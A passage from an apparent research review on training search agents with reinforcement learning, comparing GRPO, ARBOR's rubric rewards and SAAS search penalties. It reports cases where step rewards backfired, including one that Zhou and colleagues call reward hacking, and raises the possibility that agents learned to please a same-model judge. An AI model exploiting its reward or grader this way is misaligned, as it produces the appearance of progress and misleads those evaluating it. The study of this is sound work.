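If all five attempts at the opera question correctly answer "Vienna", or all five are wrong, they receive the same reward. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *ARBOR* that every attempt received the same reward in 41% to 48% of the groups in their training runs.

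ARBOR uses written criteria, or *rubrics*, to tell such attempts apart:

1. A language model compares good and bad attempts at a question and drafts rubrics about the search process, such as whether the agent stopped once it had enough evidence.
2. ARBOR keeps a draft only if it separates the attempts and its scores agree with the quality of their answers.
3. The language model merges the surviving drafts into general rubrics that apply to any question. ARBOR later drops those that stop being informative.
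4. For each group, a judge compares pairs of attempts under two of the rubrics. ARBOR adds a tenth of the resulting score, measured from the group's average, to the ordinary reward.

The rubrics created reward differences in 32% to 42% of the groups that had none. That doesn't show that the judge preferred the better attempts, since random scores would also create differences. A mistaken judge could do the most harm in these groups. If two correct attempts earn 1.05 and 0.95, dividing by the standard deviation turns that small gap into advantages of +1 and −1.

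The effect on answers is therefore more informative. The table gives averages over four multi-hop test sets:

| Qwen3 model | Exact match, GRPO | Exact match, ARBOR | LLM judge, GRPO | LLM judge, ARBOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 46.1% | 47.9% | 55.6% | 59.6% |
| 8B | 46.9% | 48.9% | 56.9% | 61.1% |
| 14B | 49.8% | 51.3% | 60.8% | 62.8% |

The same Qwen model wrote the rubrics, compared the attempts and graded the final answers, so the agents may have learned to write in a way that it scores highly. Liu and colleagues report the same trend with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the grader. The exact-match gains of 1.5 to 2.0 points are a safer estimate, because they don't depend on a judge. These results concern answers, so they are only indirect evidence that the agents searched better.

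Reusing the rubrics seems to matter. When the group drew rubrics from comparing attempts but discarded them after one use, the LLM judge scored the 14-billion-parameter agent 0.7 points below plain GRPO. When the group instead wrote fixed rubrics for each question, the agent scored 4.1 points below.

### When step rewards backfire

An agent can earn a step reward without getting better at the task. In each of these cases, the behaviour that the reward targeted changed as intended but accuracy suffered:

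| Reward | Intended effect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| For retrieving text that contains the answer, continued past about step 50 (Wang and colleagues) | Recall kept rising | Exact match dropped abruptly |
| The same, minus 0.2 for a faulty run (Wang and colleagues) | Faulty runs after stage 1 fell from 14.6% to 5.1% | 34.7% after both stages, compared with 36.3% without the penalty |
| Fixed penalty for searching (Tang and colleagues) | Searches fell sharply | Below outcome-only training, with a collapse around step 250 |
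| For using search results, from the start of training (Zhou and colleagues) | Information-to-thought score of 0.766 instead of 0.697 | 43.3% instead of 44.7% |

Zhou and colleagues call the last case reward hacking, meaning that the agent exploits the reward instead of doing what its designers wanted. That description may be too strong, because the agent was still about as accurate as ordinary Search-R1 (43.1%) and its reasoning may have improved. An independent judge of the reasoning could show whether it did.

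Delaying the extra reward or penalty helped in several of these experiments. VERITAS-R1 rewards only the final answer for one pass through the data, then phases in the extra reward. SAAS starts penalising searches only after accuracy stops improving. When Tang and colleagues skipped that first stage, their 3-billion-parameter agent's accuracy fell from 45.8% to 40.9%.

SAAS also adjusts its penalty to what the agent currently knows. During training, the agent attempts each question both with and without search. If at least two attempts without search succeed, SAAS penalizes every search on that question. If only attempts with search succeed, it penalizes searches beyond the fewest used in any correct attempt. The penalty applies only to correct attempts.

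At 7 billion parameters, the SAAS agent averaged 0.97 searches and 48.7% accuracy, compared with 1.25 searches and 42.9% for Search-R1. It still searched on 45.9% of the questions it could answer from memory. The smaller SAAS agent also beat Search-R1 on average, but scored lower on Natural Questions (43.6% against 45.0%).

Even this penalty can favour guessing. If one attempt at the opera question finds Marten's name with one search and then correctly guesses "Vienna", the fewest searches in a successful attempt is one. An attempt that searches again to confirm the birthplace would then be penalised.

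### Would larger models benefit too?

The models in these experiments had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and most of the questions had short answers that an agent could find on Wikipedia. The effect of size was inconsistent even within that range. ARBOR's gain, as scored by the LLM judge, was 4.2 points at 8 billion parameters and 2.0 at 14 billion. SAAS was 2.2 points more accurate than HiPRAG at 3 billion and 1.1 points less accurate at 7 billion.

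A larger model stores more facts, so it could safely skip more searches and probably makes fewer memory errors for a step reward to correct. If most of HiPRAG's accuracy gain comes from correcting such errors, the same bonus might eliminate more searches in a larger model but improve its answers less.
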